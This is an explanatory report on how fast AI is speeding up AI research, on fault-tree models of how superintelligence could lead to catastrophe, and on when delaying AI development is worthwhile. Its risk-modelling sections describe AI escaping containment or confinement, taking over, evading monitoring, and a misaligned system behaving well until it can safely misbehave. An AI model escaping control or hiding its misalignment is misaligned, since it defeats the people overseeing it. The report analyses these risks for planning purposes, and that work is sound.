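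*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts this race into the growth model. Let k be the percentage by which research capacity rises when software improves by 1%. The simple model sets k at 1. In the paper, k eventually settles at the smaller of two numbers, one for how fast effective compute grows and one for how fast research is freed up as human-only work shrinks. Growth then accelerates if λ × k exceeds β. With the earlier values of λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, k has to be above 0.71. If human-only work shrank so slowly that k was 0.5, growth would slow even with the same λ and β, and each doubling would take 1.11 times as long as the last.

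### Anthropic's internal figures

Most of the public numbers on AI's contribution come from Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. An AI system may use more lines than a person would for the same job, and when code takes less effort to produce, people are more likely to build things they would once have skipped. Some of this extra work is useful. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent four years on it, so it should not be counted as four years saved.

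Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that producing eight times as much code implies that research speeds up by a factor of more than two, provided that the lines are as good and as concise as before. In a simple calculation where extra code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else, output rises by a factor of 2.8 (the square root of eight) if coding was half of the work, and by a factor of 2 (the cube root) if it was a third. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. One objection in the discussion of Kwa's note was that developers now test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before, in which case most of the new code goes into ideas that fail.

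Surveys have a different weakness, which is that respondents can misjudge how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. A trial described in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) gives good reason to discount such answers, because AI tools slowed developers by 19% while the developers felt faster. Newer models do speed people up, but that does not make people better at judging by how much. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

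"Four times" is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the strong reading to be that AI is as useful to staff as being able to do everything four times faster without it, including meetings and thinking. It considers this very unlikely. A weaker reading, that staff produce four times as many scripts and charts, is much easier to believe.

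Controlled tests avoid these problems but cover less of the job. Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program is, so it doesn't indicate how much faster Anthropic can train a real model. The results do show that AI now far outperforms people at a research task with a fixed goal and a clear score.

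The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked various models for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Choosing what to work on is therefore still largely a human job, and by Amdahl's law its share of the work limits the overall speedup.

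### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

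METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the change. Another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

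METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. There is some basis for that trust, because METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. But METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during the work and declined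 it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's contribution.

The private data at least make Anthropic's public statements look cautious. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

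A new training method is a plausible alternative explanation for the benchmark evidence. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Nobody attributed that change to AI doing research, since the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement may therefore have doubled just once, when it adopted the same training method. This would also explain why the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 when other developers' models are included.

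METR's position is partly compatible with this, because METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the jump in late 2025. The dispute is over what has kept the pace up since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the results for public models alone would fit a single step at Mythos Preview, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule out that explanation. Those scores rest on few data points and on Anthropic's own testing. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores.

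Benchmarks can mislead in other ways. As models approach full marks, the remaining questions become a poorer measure of ability, and METR warns that this is happening to Anthropic's benchmarks. A combined index has no natural unit, so gaining points twice as fast need not mean progressing twice as fast in any other sense. Developers also train hardest on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures but none on a fourth, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Models may also have improved less at work without a clear right answer.

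### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids several of these problems. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after the first stage of training but before developers teach it to do tasks. Unlike a test, it has no perfect score that a model can reach. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The change is striking because, under the power law that usually describes scaling, the curve would flatten if compute grew steadily.

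AI may not have caused this speedup. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests instead that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining and then solved the problem. A backlog of ordinary human research and unused computing power, or compute overhang, would then have taken effect within months. The size of the speedup doesn't rule this out. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. That seems like too much for a two-year backlog, but if pretraining was stuck for two years, the old rate was abnormally low and is a poor baseline. The same pattern at a company without such a backlog would be better evidence that AI contributed.

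Anthropic has since published its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so anyone tracking loss alone would have missed the jump to reasoning models.

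The main measurements, put side by side, show how little "AI research is going X times faster" means without a unit:

| What someone measured | Multiple | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer | 8 | 2024 |
| Output, as Anthropic's research staff estimate it | 4 | Working without AI |
| Anthropic's benchmark progress | 1.9 | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 | The earlier trend |
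| Fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7 | 2022 to early 2026 |

Only the second row tries to isolate the effect of AI. The others compare two periods, between which much else changed.

### From a speed-up to a forecast

Doubling the pace of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that speed-up from METR's result. If computing power grows no faster than before, the whole acceleration in effective compute must come from algorithms, which Cotra estimates would have to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms depend on labour and on computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because ideas have become harder to find after months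 of faster progress. Informal reports from Anthropic staff put the labour speed-up at about twelve times.

The calculation magnifies any error in the benchmark figure it starts from. With the growth factors used earlier (3.75 a year for computing power and 3 for algorithms), and with 80% of the acceleration due to AI, a benchmark figure of 1.9 implies that researchers work 6.7 times faster, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. A figure of 1.4 implies that they work only 2.9 times faster. By Amdahl's law, a 6.7-fold speed-up is possible only if AI greatly accelerates at least 85% of research work, compared with 66% for a 2.9-fold speed-up and more than 90% for Cotra's tenfold speed-up. Anthropic describes setting the direction as a single-digit percentage of the work, so a tenfold speed-up isn't absurd, but it leaves almost no room for meetings, waiting and mistakes.

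Forecasters disagree mainly about whether the speed-up will compound. METR's estimate implies that Anthropic made two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in the year to October 2026. Three illustrative continuations all start from there:

| Each further two years' worth of progress takes | Next three blocks take | If the pattern never broke |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the last | 10.5 months | Unlimited progress within 1 year |
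| 0.87 times as long | 27 months | Unlimited progress within 6.7 years |
| The same time | 36 months | Steady progress at twice the old pace |

The first row resembles the extrapolation in the subtitle of Cotra's article, which reaches superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive. The last row is what nostalgebraist's explanation suggests. One year of data with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't distinguish between the two rows.

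The assessment nevertheless changed many forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the reactions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months, and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at not far below 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting. As recently as August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) had said only that agents might match people at months-long research projects in under a decade.

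Anthropic sketches three futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people choose the direction, or AI builds its successors without them. It thinks current evidence points to the second and that the first is unlikely, and it would like the world to have the option of a pause. Others expect limits to slow progress sooner. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic's redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

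For someone deciding now, the range of these forecasts matters more than their midpoint. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback in case 2027 passes without an arrival.

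## Tracing how a route could end in catastrophe

The fastest route to superintelligence is not necessarily the most dangerous, so someone deciding what to hasten or delay also has to know which events would turn a route into a catastrophe and which of them people could prevent. Engineers in other hazardous industries work this out with fault trees. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's first large-scale use to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety.

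### Fault trees and influence diagrams

A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards to its causes. At each level, a "gate" shows how the events below combine to produce the event above. An AND gate means that all of them must happen, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. For example, a house burns down if a fire starts AND nobody puts it out in time. The fire starts if a wire overheats OR a pan catches fire. People can prevent the event above an AND gate by blocking any one of the events below it, but for an OR gate they have to block them all.

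An influence diagram adds decisions. An arrow from a decision to an event means that the decision changes how likely the event is. Installing a smoke alarm would have an arrow to "nobody puts it out in time" but none to the overheating wire.

### Barrett and Baum's six conditions

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used both kinds of diagram to map how recursive self-improvement could end badly. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself until it becomes a superintelligence. The superintelligence gains enough power to take over the world, and then uses that power in a way that causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

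- A takeoff from AI to superintelligence is possible.
- Someone builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so the superintelligence can take over.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

The branch for building a seed AI consists mostly of alternatives. Developers could emulate a whole human brain, build a system modelled partly on the brain, build an AGI, or build a specialist that is weaker than people at most things but very good at programming and AI research. Today's models are closest to the specialist, but they still need people for the most important parts of training.

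Containment, in this model, is anything that keeps the AI from gaining enough power to take over. People could limit the takeoff or contain the finished superintelligence. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either measure fails, then that it fails if both do. The second version must be right, because either measure would be enough if it worked. Limits on takeoff can fail because the AI obtains more hardware, designs better hardware or writes better software, and each of these can happen quickly or slowly. Containment of a superintelligence can fail because nobody tried it or because the system escapes.

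Researchers disagreed about how to make an AI's goals safe. Some wanted to prove mathematically, before launch, that the safety measures were correct, for instance that the AI would keep its goals through every round of self-improvement. Others preferred to shape the goals during takeoff through reward and punishment, somewhat as parents raise a child. This is possible only if takeoff is slow. Either approach could fail because nobody attempts it, the theory is wrong, the code contains an error or somebody interferes.

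Barrett and Baum could not determine whether the safeguards in this branch are alternatives, so they labelled its gates "AND/OR?". Their diagram has four kinds of safeguard for a seed AI, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to correction. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an independent 30% chance of failing. The chance of overall failure is then 0.8% if one working safeguard is enough, but 76% if the AI needs all four. More precise estimates of each safeguard's chance of failing would be of little use until researchers know which gate is correct.

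### Where the five interventions act

The model includes five ways to reduce the risk. In the influence diagrams, each has arrows to particular events:

| Intervention | Event it could make less likely | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review of risky research | Someone builds a seed AI, or builds a superintelligence without containment | Reviewers may misjudge projects or never learn of them |
| Safety research and a safety culture among researchers | People fail to give the AI safe goals | Informal encouragement may lack force |
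| Stronger human capabilities | A slow takeoff exceeds its limits | The technology may come too late, or help people build unsafe AI |
| Confinement | A superintelligence escapes | Even the best design may fail |
| AI systems that restrain others | A superintelligence escapes | The restraining systems must be both able and motivated to do it |

Confinement here means restrictions built into an AI's hardware or software that limit its effect on the outside world. Stronger human capabilities would help only in a slow takeoff, because a fast one would be too fast for even enhanced people. Barrett and Baum suggest that a review board might work better on brain-like AI, which could require a large dedicated project, than on AI that emerges from existing networks.

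None of the five affects the other three conditions. People can't change whether a takeoff is physically possible, and Bostrom thought nobody could deter a superintelligence once it was able to take over. Barrett and Baum call their selection of arrows illustrative, so a missing arrow doesn't prove that nothing can be done.

### Multiplying the branches

With probabilities, the tree can compare interventions. Here is a smaller version with three conditions and illustrative numbers:

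0.5 (someone builds a seed AI) × 0.2 (containment fails) × 0.6 (its goals are unsafe) = 6%

If better containment halves the probability of containment failure, from 20% to 10%, the overall risk falls from 6% to 3%. Halving either of the other probabilities would do the same, so a planner should look for the one that is easiest to halve. A cut of ten percentage points, however, lowers the risk most when applied to the smallest probability. Cutting the probability of unsafe goals from 60% to 50%, for example, only lowers the overall risk to 5%.

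An intervention can also improve one branch and worsen another. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) points out that strong confinement could limit an AI's chances to learn what people value. Suppose confinement reduces containment failure from 20% to 15%. If it also raises the chance of unsafe goals above 80%, the total risk goes up. If confinement instead reduces containment failure to 10%, it is worth having even if unsafe goals become certain, because the total risk is then 5%.

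### When one cause drives several branches

The multiplication is correct only if the branches are independent, and they probably aren't. A developer in a hurry, for instance because a rival is close behind, is more likely to build a seed AI, skimp on containment and neglect its goals. Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers are in a hurry, and that haste changes the three probabilities as follows (again, all the numbers are illustrative):

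| | Seed AI | Containment fails | Unsafe goals | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 25.2% |
| Not in a hurry | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 12.75% |

The averages for the three branches are the same as before, but the risk is about 13% instead of 6% because the failures tend to occur together. To get the right answer by multiplying, an analyst has to estimate each probability assuming the earlier events have happened. The probability of containment failure then becomes 0.29 and that of unsafe goals 0.88, and 0.5 × 0.29 × 0.88 gives about 13%.

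The choice of intervention changes too. Halving the chance of haste lowers the risk to 6.5%, about as much as halving the probability of a branch, even though the tree doesn't include haste. A containment method that only unhurried developers adopt would barely reduce the risk, which would still be 12.6% even if the method never failed.

A similar problem arises when analysts combine experts' opinions. Baum and colleagues estimated the probabilities of three of the six conditions from the published arguments of Bostrom and of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who is more optimistic that people could teach an AI human values and would notice a deceptive one in time. They set the other three at 100% for convenience. The risk of catastrophe came to 51% using Bostrom's arguments, 10% using Goertzel's, and 26% when the two men had equal weight on each question. The 26% figure treats the questions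 as separate, so that Bostrom might be right about one and Goertzel about the next. If one of them is right about all three, and each is equally likely to be the one who is, the risk is 31%. Baum and colleagues stress that the inputs were rough guesses, and think their own preferred figure of 25% is probably too high.

According to Jackson and colleagues, most AI risk models assume independence, an assumption they consider "rarely justified". A model that is good at one step of an attack, for example, is probably good at the next. The problem persists in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), which multiplies three scores, for a model's harmful motives, its capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring. Each score is normally an average over many tests, so the product can't show whether the high scores occur in the same situations.

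One solution is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow means that one event changes the probability of another. Haste could have an arrow to each of the three branches. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks partly because new evidence about one event also updates the estimates for connected events. But these networks need many more probabilities. An event with three yes-or-no causes requires eight, and one with ten requires 1,024. An analyst with little data may do better with a few broad events and an explicit common cause than with a detailed tree.

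### Catastrophes outside the tree

The easiest omission to fix is that the tree leaves out superintelligence that people build directly, without recursive self-improvement. In a companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (2017), Barrett and Baum use a simpler tree with an OR gate at this point. Scaling, new paradigms and collectives of agents could all be added as inputs to that gate.

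Misuse needs its own tree, because a person can do enormous harm with an AI that works as intended and never takes over. Gradual loss of control also needs one. In that case, people hand decisions to many AI systems, perhaps for good reasons each time, until they can no longer take them back. Barrett and Baum also assume in their model that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts permanent loss of control as a catastrophe even if people survive and prosper. It describes a different sequence for this outcome, in which authority passes to AI, human influence erodes and the means of restoring it disappear. It rejects a single multiplication for all AI risks, because the pathways don't share the same conditions.

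The model is also of little use when several systems compete. If ten projects each carried an independent 6% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 46%. If they all succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 6%. A common cause therefore lowers the risk when any one failure is enough (an OR gate), although it raises the risk when every failure is required (an AND gate). Neither figure accounts for one system stopping or provoking another.

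A fault tree also doesn't show how people learn from failure. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith describes how a harmful but limited incident could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, which would make later failures less likely. He explains that this might not be enough, because capabilities could grow too quickly for people to respond, or a misaligned system could behave well until it could safely misbehave. Carlsmith also assigned probabilities to a chain of premises, and put the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at over 10%.

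*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) covers this subject more broadly but in less detail. It has a flowchart for each of six risks, leading from a hazard through an event to its consequences: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and conflict between states. For sudden loss of control, the hazard is the superintelligence itself, and most opportunities to intervene come before anyone builds it. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is generally capable AI, which people want for its benefits, so most interventions have to come later, in how society uses AI and supports people who lose their jobs.

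Chin's approach makes it easier to see that different catastrophes call for different remedies, but Barrett and Baum's is better for examining one catastrophe closely. A fault tree includes alternative causes, while each of Chin's flowcharts follows a single example. The flowchart for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction. Chin also gives no probabilities.

### Events to watch and numbers to find

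Even without probabilities, a tree shows a planner which events to watch and where to intervene. Some events would be much more informative than others, so the planner needs to narrow the list. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three skilled forecasters about which events would change their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions and ranked them by how much each answer would shift forecasters' estimates, allowing for how likely the event was, so a dramatic event that will almost certainly never happen ranks low. Among questions due for an answer by 2030, those in the study were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. Only eight forecasters supplied the ratings, so the ranking is tentative. The top-ranked question was whether AI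 would cause large-scale deaths and governments would respond ineffectively. Because that would come rather late to serve as a warning, a planner also needs earlier milestones.

Estimating the probabilities would require evidence on every branch of the tree and on how the branches depend on one another. Benchmarks can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not how often that ability would lead to harm. Incident reports often leave out what the AI contributed. Most of the numbers would have to come from experts. Barrett and Baum propose that AI specialists settle the structure of the tree and forecasting specialists estimate its numbers. One method they describe treats each opinion as a count of imaginary trials. If one expert expects two failures in ten and another expects three in five, the pooled estimate is five in fifteen, or 33%. They warn that such pooling can hide why the experts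 disagreed.

Nobody can check the model against past catastrophes of this kind, because none has happened. Analysts can vary each number to see which ones affect the result, and focus on those. They can also build several models with different structures. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give very different estimates of the total risk but rank the interventions in the same order, and that ranking may be all a funder needs to choose between them.

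## Deciding whether a development should come sooner or later

A fault tree shows which events to prevent, but one invention can make some of them more likely and others less likely. Better coding tools, for example, help safety researchers test their ideas and also help a careless developer build a seed AI. The planner therefore needs a way to judge the invention's overall effect and whether it would be safer earlier or later.

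### From a principle to five questions

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development has changed little since 2002. In *Existential Risks*, it meant delaying the use of dangerous technologies and hastening the use of beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, he wanted faster work on vaccines, drugs and sensors, and slower work on biological weapons. He considered an advance neutral if it helped attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country made it. The 2014 version covers developing technologies as well as using them, and also favours technologies that protect against natural dangers.

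In 2012, AI risk researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the principle to "differential intellectual progress", which covers ideas as well as technologies. They wanted scientific and philosophical work on making AI safe to outpace work on making it capable. The change matters because much of what could reduce the risk, such as wiser institutions or a better understanding of how an AI acquires its goals, isn't a technology.

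Neither version says what to do about a technology that is both dangerous and beneficial, as most are. For those, a planner can ask five questions in order:

1. Does the technology raise or lower state risk, and does it raise or lower step risk?
2. Which other technologies does it bring closer?
3. Who would get it first?
4. Would it arrive anyway, and how much later?
5. Can anyone change its speed?

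Suppose a new method makes viruses easier to engineer. It adds 0.2 percentage points a year to the risk of a global catastrophe until better defences arrive ten years later, or 2 percentage points in total. (All the numbers are illustrative.) If a laboratory delays the method by three years and the defences still arrive on time, the dangerous period shrinks to seven years and the risk falls by 0.6 percentage points. But vaccine researchers may need the same method. If the delay also holds up the defences by three years, the dangerous period still lasts ten years and the total risk stays the same.

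The answers to the later questions can reduce the benefit further. If a second laboratory would publish the method four months after the first one gave it up, the first laboratory's restraint saves at most 0.07 points. A funder with a one-in-ten chance of persuading the first laboratory can then expect to save less than 0.01 points. If the first laboratory is careful and the second is not, the first laboratory's restraint may make things worse.

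### State risk and step risk

The first question depends on the distinction between state risk and step risk in Bostrom's 2014 book. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. *State vs. step risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry, gives the example of asteroids, because a collision becomes more likely the longer people go without a way to deflect them. Step risk comes from making a transition, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes. State risk is therefore a reason to leave the vulnerable condition quickly, while step risk by itself is no reason to hurry or to wait.

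*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) separates the state risk of spending time at a given level of AI capability from the step risk of advancing to a higher one. If researchers work at half speed, they spend twice as long at each level, which doubles the state risk. The models still advance just as far, so the step risk stays the same. If nothing else changed, slowing down could only do harm. The case for delay depends on people using the extra time to make the models, or the next step, safer.

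### How long to wait

A short formula shows how much delay is worthwhile. Let s be the state risk per year, p the step risk if people took the step today, and k the rate at which preparation lowers that step risk. After a wait of T years:

total risk ≈ sT + p × e^(−kT)

The first term grows with the wait and the second shrinks. Waiting pays for as long as it removes step risk faster than it adds state risk. Step risk falls at a rate of k × p × e^(−kT) a year, so the best moment to stop is when this equals s. Solving for T gives:

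T = ln(kp ÷ s) ÷ k

If kp is no larger than s, the best wait is zero. Adding the two risks is an approximation that works well while both are small. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) derives the trade-off without this approximation. In its example, step risk falls by 10% a year and the state risk is 0.1% a year. With a starting step risk of 10%, the formula gives a best wait of 23 years. The total risk is then 3.3%, of which 2.3 percentage points come from waiting. If the state risk is 1% a year, the best wait is zero, because the first year of waiting adds as much risk as it removes.

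Other illustrative values, all with a starting step risk of 10%, give very different answers:

| State risk a year (s) | Safety progress a year (k) | Best wait | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | 10% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 35 years | 8.5% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 23 years | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 8 years | 1.0% |
| 1% | 10% | None | 10% |
| 1% | 50% | 3 years | 5.2% |

Waits are longest when progress is slow but real, because fast progress soon completes the work and without progress there is nothing to wait for. When waiting is worthwhile at all, the step risk left at the end is s ÷ k, however large it was at the start, which is about 1% in Binder's example. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

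### The disputed quantity

Most disagreement about delay is about k. Time alone doesn't lower the step risk, so k is zero if nobody prepares. A 23-year wait without preparation would raise the total risk in Binder's example from 10% to 12.3%.

Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan's model assumes that each month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger, or 64% a year, compared with 10% a year in Binder's example. Gan chose the 8.3% figure to reproduce the AI Futures Project's judgement that a government cap on risk would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, so the figure is only as reliable as that judgement.

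How much a pause helps also depends on what laboratories do with their computing power. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that moves its capability researchers' chips to safety work learns about safety 2.16 times as fast as usual. One that uses all its chips to serve customers learns half as fast as usual, and even that rate depends on Gan's assumption that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing.

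State risk can change during development too. In the same scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to outdoing the top human experts in 18 months, and the models become more dangerous to run as they improve. A month's pause is most valuable at the start, and by month 16 a pause at the usual level of safety research does net harm. Pausing later becomes more worthwhile if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings go out of date. If research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to begin a year-long pause is month nine. Even then, that delay adds only 3 percentage points to a benefit of about 45.

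Doubt about k shortens the best wait but needn't eliminate it. Someone who thinks k is equally likely to be zero or 10%, and who otherwise accepts Binder's numbers, should plan to wait 16 years instead of 23. They should also end the wait early if the research isn't making progress.

### Counting the deaths that delay would allow

So far, s has been the yearly risk of a catastrophe for all humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts ordinary deaths instead. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence with safe goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. He adopts a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. According to *Superintelligence 27*,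 another part of the reading group's notes, he had already noted in his 2014 book that this perspective favours speed.

His simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If new medicine from a superintelligence kept everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. A launch with a chance x of killing everyone therefore gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever x is below 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33%.

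The version with waiting has a formula much like the earlier one:

T = ln[p(m₀ + k) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)] ÷ k

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before a launch, 2.5%, and m₁ is the rate after a successful one, 0.07%. Ordinary mortality has taken the place of state risk, and it is 25 times the 0.1% in Binder's example, so the best waits are much shorter. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these among others:

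| Risk falls each year by | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

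Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually modest. This conclusion is fairly robust when safety research is fast, but not when it is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch now. If people also value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best choice is again to launch now.

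Attitudes to risk matter even more. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He allows for this with a standard measure of risk aversion, which he sets at 0.26 based on research in health economics. In his simplest calculation, which takes the 40 and 1,400 years as certain, this lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%. A value of 0.9 would lower it to 30%. At 1 or above, no chance of immediate death is acceptable, however long the life on offer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar threshold in a model of economic growth. When risk aversion is above 1, the model's planner tolerates very little risk of extinction, no matter how fast AI would make the economy grow. That measure applies to consumption and Bostrom's to years of life, so one value can't simply replace the other, but his very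 high limits on acceptable risk do depend on assuming low risk aversion.

The average also hides conflicts between people's interests. Suppose safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year. Bostrom's formula then implies that someone with 10 years left to live should want a launch once the risk is below 48%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait until it is below 13%. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would make the best date earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

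Bostrom's most practical suggestion is to reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to move fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause after reaching AGI is 1.3 years. If the five years before AGI could be shortened, the best plan would be to skip them entirely and still pause for 1.3 years, so the launch would come 3.7 years before AGI was originally due.

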